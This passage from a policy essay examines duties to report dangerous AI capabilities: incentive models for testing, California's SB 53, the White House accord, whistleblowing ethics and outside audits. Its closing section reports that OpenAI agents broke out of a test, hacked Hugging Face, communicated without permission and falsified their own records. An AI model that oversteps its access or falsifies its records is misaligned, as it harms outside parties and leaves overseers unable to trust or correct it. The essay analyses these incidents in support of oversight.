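| No reporting duty | 20 | 0.1 × (50 − 20) = 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Public reporting duty | 35 | 0.1 × (50 − 35) = 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Public duty, plus an expected penalty of 1 for not testing | 35 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Confidential reporting duty | 25 | 0.1 × (50 − 25) = 2.5 | 2 | Yes |

The company responds to the duty by not testing, so the law produces no report and leaves a one in ten chance of a danger that nobody knows about. An expected penalty of $1 million for not testing restores the incentive to test. Confidentiality also restores it if it keeps the cost of a report low enough. The last row assumes that a confidential report raises R by only $5 million.

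The result depends heavily on the numbers. If public reporting raised R to $29 million instead of $35 million, the company would still test. A developer may also test how good its model is at biology because customers will pay for that, and the same experiments can reveal dangerous abilities. It can't avoid every discovery by cutting the testing budget, since some dangers turn up in ordinary use.

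L includes only the company's own loss. If the danger would cost the public $2 billion, a test that reliably prevented it would be worth $200 million on average, a hundred times what the test costs. Making the company liable for all of the harm would raise L to $2 billion, and the company would then run the test regardless of any duty to report. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after a biological attack it could be hard to prove which model had helped. A state that used liability alone would depend on a lawsuit that came after people had died and might fail.

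### Required tests, regular reports and confidentiality

The most direct reply is to require companies to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly regulate how firms look for risks, it should also require them to disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. For example, American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A required test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could have the same weakness if it covered only known pathogens and the danger came from a new one.

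Still, a minimum requirement would be better than none. Polinsky and Shavell give a reason that holds even where disclosure doesn't discourage testing. A firm doesn't usually capture the full benefit of what it learns. In the simple case where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, information about risk under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, so firms left to themselves would test too little.

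Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company has an incentive to skip them or do them badly. SB 53's quarterly summaries come close to this arrangement, and the main safeguard is the company's own framework. The worked example uses an expected penalty of $1 million. If a company skipped a test that its framework promised, the expected penalty would be that high only if the Attorney General were certain to discover the omission, prove it and win the maximum fine. Anything above $500,000 would be enough in that example, but even that would take a better than even chance of the maximum fine, and the company can avoid the risk by promising less in its framework.

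Regular reports help because companies must file them whether or not they have found a problem. A company that must report every three months can't escape that duty by not looking for bad news, and if it left the section on biological risk blank, people would ask why. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued that a fixed schedule also removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release. For incidents, Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full account once the company has dealt with the problem.

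Kolt and colleagues expected mandatory reporting to make companies more careful. If outside experts could check developers' claims about safety, less cautious companies would have a reason to spend more on it. In the worked example, L would be larger for a company that had plainly failed to look for a danger that later came out. This is plausible where outsiders can compare companies, but less so where a report contains only a date and a short statement.

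Confidentiality makes reporting less risky and also addresses a different fear, that a warning will help a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability once it has verifiable evidence. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it may also reveal the laboratory's progress to a rival, which may then speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories lose the most from being chased, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce that effect. These results come from a mathematical model, not observations of real companies, but if they are roughly right, a voluntary system would receive the fewest warnings from the developers whose warnings are most needed.

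Confidentiality is the remedy that current law provides most fully. Arnold and Llerena think some of the state laws go too far, because they restrict officials from sharing companies' internal-use assessments with those who could act on them, such as federal agencies with national security expertise. The law only partly provides for regular reports, through California's quarterly summaries and the European Code's six-monthly updates.

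The American laws are weakest on minimum testing. Illinois's audits should make it harder for a company to skip tests it has promised, but the company chooses which tests to promise. The European Code comes closest to solving this problem because new evidence can oblige a signatory to repeat its assessment, but a company could delay reassessment by deliberately avoiding such evidence.

### Cost, trade secrets and federal rules

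Opponents of wider duties have reasonable concerns about cost. OpenAI said that tightening security around its training and tests in 2026 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That was the cost of safeguards rather than of reports. A short statement to the state costs very little, but producing the evidence behind it can be expensive, and a law that also set minimum tests would impose that expense on every company it covered.

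Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that describing how a company uses its unreleased models could reveal its working methods, and that describing its monitoring in detail could help an attacker evade it. The paper suggests that developers publish only high-level summaries of how they use the models, such as writing code or generating training data. Kolt and colleagues would send commercially sensitive details only to the government, and share information about risks with outside experts and with other developers that also contribute information. These proposals answer most of the objection if the government can keep the details confidential.

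Companies have also said they would prefer a single set of federal rules. In 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that a company that followed federal or international guidelines should not also have to follow California's, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and suspected that it just wanted fewer bills.

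The argument for federal rules is a good one whatever OpenAI's motives were. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger duties, expect the federal government to take the lead on serious threats to national security, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. But Congress has not passed such a law, so a company that resists state duties while it waits for federal ones is in practice asking for no legal duty in the meantime.

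### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In July, its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, an incident that arguably fell outside the act's reporting duties. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the act. The company had fought SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, though it later backed the stronger laws in New York and Illinois.

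OpenAI wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

The proposal would have addressed the weakness in the worked example, because a duty to monitor requires developers to look for problems. But it covered only models that break into other people's systems, so it would not have required the safety engineer's company to look for or report a model's help with biological weapons.

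Some observers suspected that OpenAI would gain from the change. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and committees could create a "moat" that protected established companies from newer ones. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs that large firms can. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. His company specialises in AI control systems, and such a law might well increase demand for them.

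How much the suspicion matters depends on who would have to comply. If the new requirements kept SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers, most start-ups would be exempt. The burden would fall on companies that had just crossed the threshold and had to compete with much richer ones. A useful rule shouldn't be rejected just because OpenAI might well have had a commercial motive, but the possible motive is a reason to look closely at how OpenAI defined a serious incident, since the definition covered the kind of failure it had already disclosed and left out others.

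Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, found the company's claim to have supported the bill "a little funny", The Next Web reported. He still welcomed the request, because many policymakers had not yet grasped that a model can be dangerous before its release, and it helped that they heard this from OpenAI.

OpenAI made its request very late, within two weeks of the end of California's legislative session (Jefferson Public Radio, *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed*, 2026). SB 53's reporting rules appear to be unchanged. OpenAI did not say at the time whether it would monitor its models in training if the legislature failed to act.

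### The White House accord

The federal response was voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump published what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its designers intend), and to give the staff who oversee the models enough power to do so. They also agreed to work with independent auditors. An independent committee of each company's board would review reports on its internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies also said they would work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical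 systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). No law backs this commitment, which covers a similar subject to OpenAI's request to California five weeks earlier.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it.

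A voluntary accord does have some advantages. Companies can agree to it in weeks and revise it as the technology changes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had already made an earlier congressional report on AI policy obsolete, and a statute can go out of date too. The accord also includes Meta, which declined to sign the European Code. Companies may take a public promise to the president seriously even if no court can enforce it, especially when the public is worried. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, quoted by The Straits Times, found that 73% of Americans worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm.

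But California had already tried relying on companies' voluntary commitments. Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn them into law, so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company under commercial pressure could therefore narrow an audit without breaking its promise.

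If the safety engineer's employer had signed the accord, her finding might reach an auditor or the board committee. That would be better than leaving it with a manager who ignored it, and the board could order the company to withdraw the model. But the commitments Duball describes do not include telling a public body about a danger. The audits and internal reviews could work as promised without anyone except the company and its auditors learning what she found.

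## The case that employees have a duty to speak

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking their industry to let them talk about its dangers. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Five still worked there when the letter was published. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

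The signers pointed out that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not, including what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signers argued that until governments oversee the industry effectively, few people besides current and former employees can hold a company accountable. But confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signers came from legal conduct.

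They asked companies to commit to four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with money they have already earned;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise;
- to support a culture in which staff can criticise the company's technology openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
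- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going to the public.

The first request drew on the experience of one signer, Daniel Kokotajlo. He had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

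### From a right to a duty

All four commitments are promises by companies. The signers claimed a right to warn, which is a claim against an employer who would stop or punish them. They did not write that an employee who knows of a danger must use that right, and people may choose not to use many of their rights.

Engineers have drawn this distinction in their own profession. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers once considered the case of an engineer at a defence contractor who objected to unsatisfactory plans and wasted public money. It concluded that he had an ethical right, but no obligation, to keep pressing the matter as a question of personal conscience. The board noted that nobody had alleged a danger to public health or safety. The safety engineer's finding about biological weapons does involve such a danger, so she can't rely on that ruling to excuse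 her silence.

The letter contains the beginnings of an argument for a duty. When very few people can hold a company to account, it matters more if one of them stays silent. The signers said this was the situation as long as there was no effective government oversight, and California and the European Union have since introduced some. But that oversight makes only a limited difference to the engineer's discovery. Her company does not have to report it to California, and the European duty to revise a risk assessment helps only once the company knows of a reason to revise it.

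Being one of the few people who could help is not quite enough to create a duty. A retired biologist who happened to try the same questions on the model would also be one of the few. Philosophers who write about whistleblowing disagree about what more is needed, and so about when the engineer must speak and to whom.

### De George on preventing harm

The best-known conditions come from the American philosopher Richard De George, who set them out in the early 1980s in a discussion of the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them. De George thought that engineers and other workers in large corporations may go public about the safety of a product if

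1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They are obliged to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company's policy is wrong; and
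5. they have strong evidence that going public "will in fact prevent" the harm.

On the day of her discovery, the engineer fails conditions 2 and 3, so De George would not even permit her to go to a newspaper. Suppose she tells her manager, who replies that the next version, due in two months, will fix the problem. The model stays on sale in the meantime. She gets the same answer from the head of safety. She should then go to the board, but an ordinary engineer may have no practical way to do that in two months. Under a softer version of the conditions, which TU Delft teaches its students, she could stop reporting internally sooner, because she would need to take only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety.

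The requirement for documented evidence is harder to meet. She has logs of what the model wrote, but whether they show "substantial help" depends on how far a person could have got without the model. Measuring that properly takes a controlled trial with volunteers, which she cannot run alone. Ford's engineers could crash a car into a barrier and look at the fuel tank, but nobody can ethically test whether the model's instructions would lead to a working weapon. An impartial biologist might find her logs alarming but not convincing, and showing them to a biologist may itself have broken her contract.

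The fifth condition causes the most trouble. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that somebody uses the model to kill 1,000 people before the fix arrives, and that publicity would force the company to act sooner and cut the chance to 1%. Going public would then save ten lives on average:

(0.02 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 10.

Few people get the chance to do that much good. Yet she has no strong evidence that speaking "will in fact prevent" the harm, as De George requires. The chance of an attack is only 2% without her warning, and her warning would halve it. Taken literally, De George's condition would mean that hardly anyone ever had to warn the public about an unlikely disaster, which seems wrong. An inspector who believes a dam has a 2% chance of collapsing this year ought to tell the people who live below it.

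De George seems to have relaxed the condition himself. His 1990 version, as *The De George Criteria* reports it, requires "a reasonable chance of success", and TU Delft's version requires good reason to believe that speaking will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. Requiring that speaking will probably work is still too strict for the dam case. A better test is how far speaking reduces the expected harm, and the engineer would reduce it greatly by speaking.

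Relaxing the fifth condition this far creates a problem. An employee who believes, on no particular evidence, that a model has a one in a million chance of killing a billion people can calculate an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and by that reasoning would have a duty to go public about almost anything. If the fifth condition is about expected harm, the requirement for documented evidence has to exclude such fears. The evidence should probably show that the risk is real and that the company has misjudged it, since nobody could document a catastrophe that has not happened.

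### Davis on complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis saw a problem beyond wording. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he argued that the standard theory, of which De George's conditions are the leading example, does not fit what we know about whistleblowers. They suffer greatly for fulfilling what the theory treats as a fairly ordinary duty to prevent harm. Some expose wrongs that threaten nobody with future injury, and whistleblowers often fail to prevent any harm.

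His test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986, Boisjoly argued against launching the shuttle Challenger. NASA launched it anyway, and it broke apart, killing all seven crew members. Boisjoly then testified to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. His testimony could not save the crew, so if the purpose of whistleblowing is to prevent a particular harm, it is hard to explain why he should have testified.

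Davis based the duty to speak on complicity instead of harm. On his account, an employee must reveal what she knows when she believes that her organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work for it will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Her beliefs must be both justified and true, but she need not show that speaking will work. Boisjoly's expertise was part of what his employer had to offer the commission, so if he had kept quiet while the company gave a misleading account of the launch decision, he would have been party to the deception.

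This partly fits the engineer's position. Suppose the company used her earlier tests in the assessment it published at release. Customers and officials are then relying on her work when they believe that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. Once her managers know the assessment is wrong and don't correct it, she is helping to mislead people, whether or not a warning would prevent an attack. A colleague who maintains the billing system contributes much less to that wrong, even if he has heard about the finding.

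But the complicity theory has trouble explaining why the engineer should speak up on the day she discovers the problem. Only she knows about it, so the company is selling a dangerous product in good faith and arguably is not yet doing anything wrong for her to be complicit in. If she deletes the logs and says nothing, the company stays innocent. Yet she clearly ought to tell someone because people may get hurt, which is the reason De George started from.

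The theory also covers only current members of an organisation. Eight of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter had already left, and some of them may have known things the public needed to hear. An engineer who resigned quietly would stop contributing, but the model would stay on sale. Davis could reply that the engineer's past work still supports the assessment, but then the restriction to current members looks arbitrary.

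Defenders of the standard theory answer that the supposed paradoxes come from misreading it, or from misreading cases such as Challenger. They have a point about Boisjoly, since an honest account of one disaster may help to prevent the next. Davis's point about failure is harder to answer. If a duty to speak depends on success, employees will have the fewest duties at the companies that most reliably ignore their critics.

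### Rescue, knowledge and position

The duty to speak can also be compared to a duty to rescue. Someone who can pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond must do so even though she did nothing to put the child there. If the child is in a flooded river, most people would admire her for going in but would not condemn her for staying on the bank. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu apply this kind of reasoning to employees in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle* (2010). They think a moral duty to do good or prevent harm by whistleblowing may be defensible, but that making it a legal duty is not feasible.

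On this view, the engineer's duty applies from the first day, whether or not her company has done anything wrong. How much it demands depends on the risk to her. It more clearly requires her to tell her manager, which carries little risk, than to give a television interview that ends her career.

A rescue duty would apply equally to the retired biologist, though, and the engineer seems to owe more than he does. George Brenkert's 2010 account explains why. He argued for a principle of positional responsibility, under which people must report significant wrongdoing to someone who might prevent or correct it when their circumstances give them knowledge that others lack. A lifeguard has to enter water that a passer-by may avoid, partly because she took a job watching it. The engineer likewise took a job looking for dangers in models, and the public has some reason to count on her to report any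 she finds.

Brenkert did not think this settled what she must do. She also has obligations to her family, her colleagues and her employer, and he left her to weigh them according to her moral integrity. That is realistic, but two honest engineers with the same logs could reach opposite conclusions about their duty. Like Davis, he was concerned with wrongdoing, so his principle also fits better once the managers have decided to do nothing.

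In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2018) argue that whistleblowing is a duty only as an institutional practice, part of the ordinary way an organisation accounts for what it does. They discuss Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked secret American government documents, and conclude that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they compare this "deontic" view with the "extrema ratio" view, which treats whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience, and argue that a full assessment needs both. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, Bocchiola and Ceva link whistleblowing to an "ethics of office", under which the people who hold positions in an institution share responsibility for noticing and correcting its failures.

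For the engineer, this means that reporting the finding is part of her job, just as a bookkeeper has to report an error in the accounts. It also means that the company must give her somewhere to send the report and make someone responsible for answering it. If the company has done neither, she can still go to the press, but she would be acting as a dissenter, and nobody could fairly accuse her of neglecting a duty if she chose not to.

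This may not transfer well to a private company. Public officials hold power on behalf of citizens and owe them an account of how they use it, while an AI developer mainly answers to its owners. If frontier models can endanger thousands of strangers, the difference may not matter much. A further criticism comes from *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a response to Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti's account of corruption as a failure of accountability. The paper holds that whistleblowing should remain a last resort, and that people in a hierarchy do not all have the same power to resist bad practices. A junior engineer and a head of safety may know the same fact about a model, but only the head of safety can delay a release.

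### Whether the duty asks for heroism

Whistleblowers often suffer for what they do, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) raises the question of whether whistleblowing is therefore supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. The general principle, according to the business reference site CIO Wiki, is that people need not make huge personal sacrifices for the interests of others, even important ones. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose nearly $2 million, and it would be odd to say that anyone who took the money instead had failed in a basic duty.

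*Whistle-blowing and morality* also argues that it is inconsistent to call whistleblowing both mandatory and heroic. Engineering textbooks tell students that it is mandatory because public safety comes before loyalty to an employer. But a firefighter who enters a burning house may be doing her duty and showing great courage. The argument does show that people who call whistleblowers heroes can't assume that everyone else was obliged to do the same.

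The better reply is that even if the engineer need not sacrifice her career, she must still do whatever she can without much sacrifice, such as writing to her manager or reporting anonymously. The size of the danger matters too. If she could save ten lives on average, expecting her to give up a well-paid job seems less excessive, though reasonable people will disagree about how much she must give up.

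### When several people know

Suppose ten people on the safety team have seen the logs. Each wants the problem reported but would rather someone else did it, a situation game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Let n be the number of people who know, b the value each places on the report being made, and c what each would lose by making it. If they all reason alike and cannot coordinate, each stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody speaks is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

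If the benefit of a report is four times the burden of making it, two people who know will both stay silent about 6% of the time, and ten people will all stay silent about 21% of the time. Real colleagues talk to each other, which helps, but they can also reassure one another that someone must have dealt with it.

A moral duty that falls on everyone equally does little to solve this problem. Brenkert's principle is more useful because it assigns the duty to particular people based on what they know. A company can go further by naming one person who must pass on any finding of a given severity. Each of the ten should assume that the report has not been made until somebody confirms that it has.

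### Mistakes and dangerous information

Having many employees can also cause the opposite problem. Suppose 20 employees examine a safe model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If everyone who reaches that conclusion must go public, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Davis's requirement that the employee's belief be true doesn't help her decide whether to speak, because she can't tell from her own position whether it is true. De George's requirement of documented evidence helps more. It also helps if she shows her evidence to someone who can compare it with other people's, because if 19 colleagues found nothing, that is also evidence.

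A correct warning can also do damage. The engineer could say only that the model helps with biological weapons and leave out the instructions it gives, but an attacker would still learn which model to try. She would be imposing this risk on people who had no say in it. That is a strong reason to go to an official first, and to go public only if the official does nothing and many people probably know about the weakness already.

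### Inside the company, to a regulator or to the public

Whether the engineer has a duty to speak depends on whom she would tell. Telling her manager is an ordinary part of her job. According to a definition in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*, a whistleblower contacts someone she is not authorised to contact, inside or outside the organisation. Going over her manager's head to the board could therefore count as whistleblowing.

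| Account | Inside the company | To a regulator | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| De George | Expected first | No separate conditions | Required only with documented evidence and strong evidence of success |
| Davis | Not enough if the wrong continues | Enough if the regulator can act for the public | Required if no one suitable can act for the public |
| Rescue | Required, since it costs little | Required if the risk to her is modest | Often beyond duty |
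| Brenkert | Required if someone there can correct the wrong | Required if no one inside will | Depends on her other obligations |
| Ceva and Bocchiola | Required as part of her job | Required where it is part of the organisation's accountability | Praiseworthy as individual dissent |

All of these accounts support an internal report once managers are doing wrong, and most support one from the first day. They differ most on going public. The older theories are least developed on reporting to a regulator, because De George wrote as though going public were the only alternative to staying inside. A confidential report to a regulator usually puts the engineer at less risk than a press interview and reveals less to an attacker, so the duty to make one should require less evidence.

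That holds only if the regulator can understand what she reports. Ganz and Koch wrote in 2025 that California's government had almost no expertise in AI, though its Attorney General had announced plans to hire an expert. They suggested that American insiders might take their concerns to the EU AI Office, which had just opened a whistleblowing channel. If the official who receives her logs can't tell whether they matter, the people at risk are no safer, even though she has done what she reasonably could.

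### How a right to speak can become blame for silence

Suppose her company grants everything the 2024 signers asked for. It sets up an anonymous line to the board, and the law forbids the company to punish anyone who uses the line. The engineer raises her concern only with her manager. A year later, somebody uses the model in an attack that kills 80 people. The company's lawyers point to the policy and ask why she never used the line.

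It is partly fair to ask why an employee stayed silent when a policy protected her. If fear for her job was her excuse, protection that removes the fear also removes the excuse. But a policy can look generous without protecting her well, and then she is left without that excuse even though she could still lose her job for speaking. The company can also point to the policy as evidence of its good conduct. A procedure that seemed to give employees more freedom to follow their consciences ends up making them answerable for the organisation's ethics.

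Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu see a related shift in legislation. They divide the rights and duties involved in whistleblowing into those concerned with justice and those concerned with benevolence. Laws have developed around justice, which includes protecting people from punishment, but they find a tendency to extend these laws into benevolence, where the law would begin to require good deeds. SB 53 does not go that far, but a legislature that relies on protected employees to report what companies need not report has gone some way towards expecting them to do so.

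The engineer could be at fault without the company being any less to blame, but an inquiry may stop at the first person who knew and kept quiet, especially if the company is helping to direct it. A company could reduce this unfairness by requiring managers to log every report of a severe risk and answer it in writing. Investigators could then see that the engineer had told her manager, and ask what the manager did next.

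## Why outside investigators see less than employees

An investigator can check what the engineer's manager did with her report only if someone outside the company has a reason to ask for the records and the company hands them over. If outsiders could find dangers like the one she reported on their own, much less would depend on her conscience. In 2026, several very capable outsiders worked inside the leading developers for weeks at a time, but they still saw less than the staff did.

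### The investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented outside investigation followed the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and gives an unusually frank account of the terms they worked under.

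The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they noted gaps in the data. They took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators left most of the analysis to other AI agents.

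OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work.

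These terms were fairly generous for a voluntary arrangement, and METR praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked. Outside investigators will presumably see less at less cooperative companies.

### Unreleased models and missing records

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves, and OpenAI's staff decided how to collect it.

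On their first two visits, the outside investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, they took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

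On the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, which raised the share to a little over 90%. The investigators learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, so even an honest report written after the second visit would have left that out.

Missing records matter most when the behaviour is rare, and safety investigators are often looking for something that happened only a few times. Suppose that three agents did something alarming, and that investigators have an independent 30% chance of holding the relevant record for each. The chance that they miss all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. If they have a 90% chance of holding each record, the chance of missing all three falls to 0.1³, or one in a thousand. These figures don't describe the real investigation, because OpenAI's first set was not a random sample.

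An employee who becomes suspicious can often search the logs again. On 3 August, METR's outside investigators had to send OpenAI a written proposal for broader data. OpenAI replied that collecting all of it would take too long, and the investigators agreed to continue with what they had. They got most of the data they wanted after a second proposal ten days later.

### Time

The three investigators could not read a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They ran twelve automated searches for particular kinds of behaviour, but had no time to use much of the final output from three of the searches, including one for agents evading security checks.

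The AI agents that did the analysis wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also running about 5% of the agents in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign that it had. They also thought that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI.

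Evaluations before a release can be even more limited. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access to the model. It relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An evaluator who gets an odd result on the ninth day has one day left to investigate it, whereas an engineer at the company can return to it months later.

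### Scope, and knowing what to ask for

OpenAI said it chose these dates because the period began with an early step towards the incident and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI has also said that its agents had communicated without permission during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Those events were out of scope too.

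Shortly before the investigation began, METR published a list of questions that outsiders should ask after such an incident. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones on the list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The resulting report describes one week in great detail, but someone who wants to know how dangerous OpenAI's next model will be might care more about the questions it could not address.

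A wider scope would only partly help, because outsiders can't request records they don't suspect exist. The investigators knew about the attack on Hugging Face, so they could ask for transcripts of it. Before OpenAI spoke publicly about what its agents had been doing in May, an outsider had no particular reason to ask about that month.

Outsiders may also misunderstand the information they get. For two visits, the investigators thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. OpenAI's staff may also have been puzzled by the word, but they could ask whoever had set up the test.

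The safety engineer has the same kind of advantage because she knows which questions the company asked its model about biology before release, and can guess which ones it left out. An outside biologist might ask the model a thousand questions and still miss the one that would reveal a danger.

### Redaction and confidentiality

An outsider who notices a danger may not be free to describe it. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI allowed only thirty of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from the redactions it pointed out in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

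Anthropic removed much more from a study that METR published in November, which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

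Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

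Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since a warning that speeds up a rival can do harm. But the redactions also prevent other experts from examining evidence they might interpret differently. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to weigh it.

A confidentiality agreement can even forbid an evaluator to say that something is missing. An evaluator who found an urgent danger in confidential material would then have to break the contract or wait for the company to act. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could use, provided the company can't extend it indefinitely.

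If an engineer employed by the developer reports her finding to California's Attorney General, SB 53 probably protects her, whatever her contract says. An outside evaluator who reports the same finding has no such protection, because legislators removed evaluators from the act.

### The next invitation

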